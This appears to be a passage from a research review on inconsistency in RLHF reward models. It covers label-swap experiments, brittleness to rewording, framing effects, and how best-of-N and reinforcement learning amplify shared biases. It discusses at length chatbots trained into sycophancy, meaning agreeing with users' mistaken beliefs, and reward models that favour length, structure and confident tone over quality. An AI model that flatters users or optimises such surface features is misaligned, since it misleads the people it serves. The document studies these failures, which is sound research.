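Wu, who ran the choice-blindness experiment with raters, also tested how much label error a reward model can tolerate. Wu made copies of the HH-RLHF training set, which has 160,800 pairs, and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of pairs. Wu then trained DeBERTa-based reward models (86 million parameters) and Gemma-based ones (2 billion) on the original set and on each copy. The test set of 8,552 pairs kept its original labels.

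The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved for DeBERTa when about 16% of labels were wrong, and for Gemma when about 33% were. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scored higher, barely changed at first.

| Labels swapped | Drop in accuracy | Correlation between an answer's length and its score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 0.22 |
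| 20% | 2.5 points | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 0.15 |

Wu concludes that standard accuracy checks would miss serious damage. But the shrinking score gaps are weak evidence of this, because random flips shrink them without reversing the order of the scores until half the labels are wrong. The change in rankings is more worrying. The reward model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels when 10% of labels were swapped, and 20% differently when 30% were swapped.

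Accuracy also had little room to fall. At 50% the labels contain no information and accuracy drops 17.4 points to chance, so the model trained on the original labels must have been right on only about 67% of test pairs. The 4.5-point loss is about a quarter of that drop.

Wu reports that the correlation with length rose from 0.16 to 0.39 as the labels got worse, but the first figure is a Pearson correlation, which depends on the size of the scores, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which depends only on their order. The Pearson correlation, shown in the table, peaked at 0.29 and then fell. Still, the model with the 0.39 correlation tended to rank longer answers higher even though its training labels contained no information. So a reward model that learns little from its labels can still have biases that didn't come from them.

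Wu then swapped 30% of the labels, choosing pairs by the size of their score gap. Swapping the pairs with the largest gaps left most of the signal intact, but swapping those with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. This is surprising, since a wrong label on a clear pair produces a larger loss than a wrong label on a close one. Wu's explanation is that close pairs supply much of what a reward model learns. In both cases, every targeted label was wrong, whereas raters who waver on close pairs would get about half of them right. Swapping the close pairs therefore resembles a shared bias more than wavering.

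The last test used best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and Wu scored the selected answers with the reward model trained on the original labels. This score rose by 0.335 when the model making the selection was also trained on the original labels, but by about zero when it was trained with 50% of labels swapped. The scores that models trained on swapped labels gave their own selections still rose as N grew, which was expected because adding candidates can never lower the highest score.

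The reference scorer was thus a reward model that got about a third of test pairs wrong, so the experiment counted any bias it had learned from the original labels as quality. Random swaps also differ from human reversals because they are equally likely to help or hurt any kind of answer, whereas asking people to price bets consistently favors long shots. The experiment therefore tests the kind of inconsistency that training handles best, and may understate the harm from reversals that favor one kind of answer.

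### Contradictions that come from the reward model

A standard reward model can't form cycles, but it can still contradict itself when the wording changes and the meaning doesn't.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested this in *reWordBench* by altering the pairs in the benchmark RewardBench in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged. They paraphrased prompts and answers, added typos, put quotation marks around the text, and renamed variables in code. The table shows the results for a reward model they trained in the standard way.

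| Type of pair | Original accuracy | Accuracy after all changes | Drop from paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points |

A drop of 5 points means that at least 5% of rankings reversed, and more if some went from wrong to right. Some of the changes were adversarial, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program. An AI wrote the paraphrases, and they may not preserve the meaning exactly.

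Leading reward models were also brittle. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, correct answers always present the result in a box and wrong answers always put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the model had apparently learned to rely partly on the box. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores reduced the overall drop in accuracy on ordinary chat from 15.3 points to 7.9, but lowered accuracy on the original pairs by about 3 points.

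Vision-language reward models, which score how far an attempt at a task has progressed towards a goal, have the same weakness. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) counts how often rewording the goal moves their score for the same attempt from the failing end of a five-point scale to the succeeding end.

Reward models can also fail to respond to changes in meaning. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) paired questions that look alike but need different answers, such as what RAM stands for and what ROM stands for. A consistent model should score "Random Access Memory" higher as an answer to the first question than to the second. Reward models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as guessing, choosing the right answer for a question 54% of the time and the right question for an answer 49% of the time,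 while people scored about 82%. These models are now old, but the study also found that training a chatbot with a more consistent reward model made its answers more useful.

This inconsistency may not come from the raters at all. A person who prefers one answer about sharks to another is unlikely to change their mind because the text has extra spaces around the commas. Averaging more labels on the original wording won't help, because the reversals appear on wordings that the labels don't cover.

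### Framing effects in reward models

Other inconsistencies resemble human ones more closely. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten reward models to score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

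When asked for the best thing, nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. When they were asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though only five models showed the reversal clearly. The researchers compare this to an experiment in which people chose between two holiday destinations, one with striking advantages and drawbacks and the other unremarkable. People tended to pick the striking one both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel.

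The parallel is only partial, because the people who reversed were judging the same two holidays for the same purpose, while "best" and "worst" are different questions. A good answer to one should usually be a bad answer to the other. Some answers, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both, so the scores for the worst thing were not simply the reverse of the scores for the best thing.

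Developers normally ask raters which answer is better. Christian and colleagues suggest that this could make reward models good at telling excellent answers from decent ones but poor at telling bad ones from terrible ones. That weakness may matter for safety. In a comparison with votes by 12,515 visitors to a ranking website, the models' rankings agreed only weakly with people's, though more closely among the 100 items people ranked highest (a correlation of 0.19) than among the 100 they ranked lowest (0.08).

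The reward models also tended to favour common words, much as people often like things they have seen before. After adjusting for how positive each word was, this tendency appeared in eight of the ten models for "worst" but only two for "best". The researchers suspect that it comes from the underlying language models, which learned to predict common words before they were trained on preferences. If so, a reward model can behave like an inconsistent rater without having learned the behaviour from raters.

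### How optimisation enlarges a shared lean

The inconsistency first grows when a score replaces a win rate. If raters prefer answers with bullet points 65.5% of the time, a perfectly fitted reward model scores those answers 0.64 higher. When two answers differ only in format, the one with bullet points therefore always scores higher.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports that in data used to train many public reward models, raters chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers was structured. The researchers then had an AI add structure to answers while keeping the content, and reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time. However, the two figures come from different pairs, and people who judged the rewritten pairs usually agreed with the reward models about structure.

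Reward models' overreliance on other features was clearer. They contradicted the majority of three people on more than half of the pairs that differed in jargon or vagueness. Across all five features tested, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with one strong reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's. But reward models favored flattery about as much as people did. The comparisons with people used only 100 pairs per feature.

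Selecting the highest score enlarges the lean further. Suppose that

score = quality + 0.5 × feature

where the feature, such as a confident tone, is irrelevant to users. Among the chatbot's answers, quality and the feature are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. In a random pair, the better answer scores higher 85% of the time, so the reward model looks fairly accurate. Best-of-64 then works as follows:

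1. The score has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25) = 1.12.
2. The highest of 64 normal draws is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean.
3. The feature's correlation with the score is 0.5/1.12 = 0.45, so the selected answer has 0.45 × 2.34 = 1.05 standard deviations more of the feature than the average answer.
4. Quality has a correlation of 0.89 with the score, so it rises by 2.10 standard deviations.

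Users get better answers, but about 87% of those answers sound more confident than the chatbot's average, compared with 50% before selection. Stronger selection increases the effect: average confidence rises by 0.46 standard deviations with best-of-4 and 0.79 with best-of-16. Under reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, the rise is 0.5/β, which is 1 standard deviation at β = 0.5 and 5 at β = 0.1, if the chatbot can produce answers that extreme. If the raters' errors had nothing to do with tone, the reward model's weight of 0.5 on confidence would shrink towards zero as labels accumulated, and optimisation would have no bias to enlarge.

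### Agreeing with the user

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse one shared lean in detail. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Their result for reinforcement learning amounts to

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers) / (average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers)

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction in 55% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score lead of 0.2 for agreement. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(2) = 7.4, so the chatbot now agrees 65% of the time. A chatbot that initially agreed only 1% of the time would reach 7%, so the same rater preference does less harm when the chatbot rarely agrees before training.

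Weak optimisation shifts the model towards whichever kind of answer has the higher average score, but under strong optimisation a few very high-scoring answers can determine the direction of the change. Suppose every correction scores 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.2 and the tenth scores 0.5. The share of agreeing answers falls from 20% to 18% with β at 1, but rises to 79% with β at 0.1, where optimisation is stronger. Almost all of that 79% comes from the high-scoring tenth. Because agreeing answers score lower on average, a developer who checked only the averages would expect training to reduce sycophancy in both cases.

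Best-of-N similarly depends on the top-scoring answers. With N at 64, an answer at the 99th percentile of scores becomes 34 times as likely as it was without selection, while one at the 90th percentile becomes less than a tenth as likely. Sycophancy therefore rises if answers that agree with the user are overrepresented among the top few per cent.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief, such as a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. Best-of-N increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts. Optimisation therefore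 strengthens whichever preference the reward model has on a given question, rather than favouring flattery in general.

The reason raters would favour agreement is less certain. They may find it kinder, or they may share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, sycophancy should be worse when people judge answers to their own questions, as visitors to Arena do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but haven't tested it.

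The preference for longer answers shows how hard it is to remove a bias, even after a developer has found it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length. The preference in the human labels is modest, since an AI judge told to favour longer answers matched about 57% of human choices in both Arena's data and PRISM. But two methods of removing the effect of length from the scores made reward models less accurate overall, and more than doubled their failures on prompts where raters had good reason to want a longer answer.

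Correcting one lean can also strengthen others, because selection then depends more on whatever remains in the score. If the score in the best-of-64 example included a second irrelevant feature with the same weight, selection would raise each feature by 0.96 standard deviations. If the first were then removed from the score, the second would rise by 1.05 standard deviations instead.
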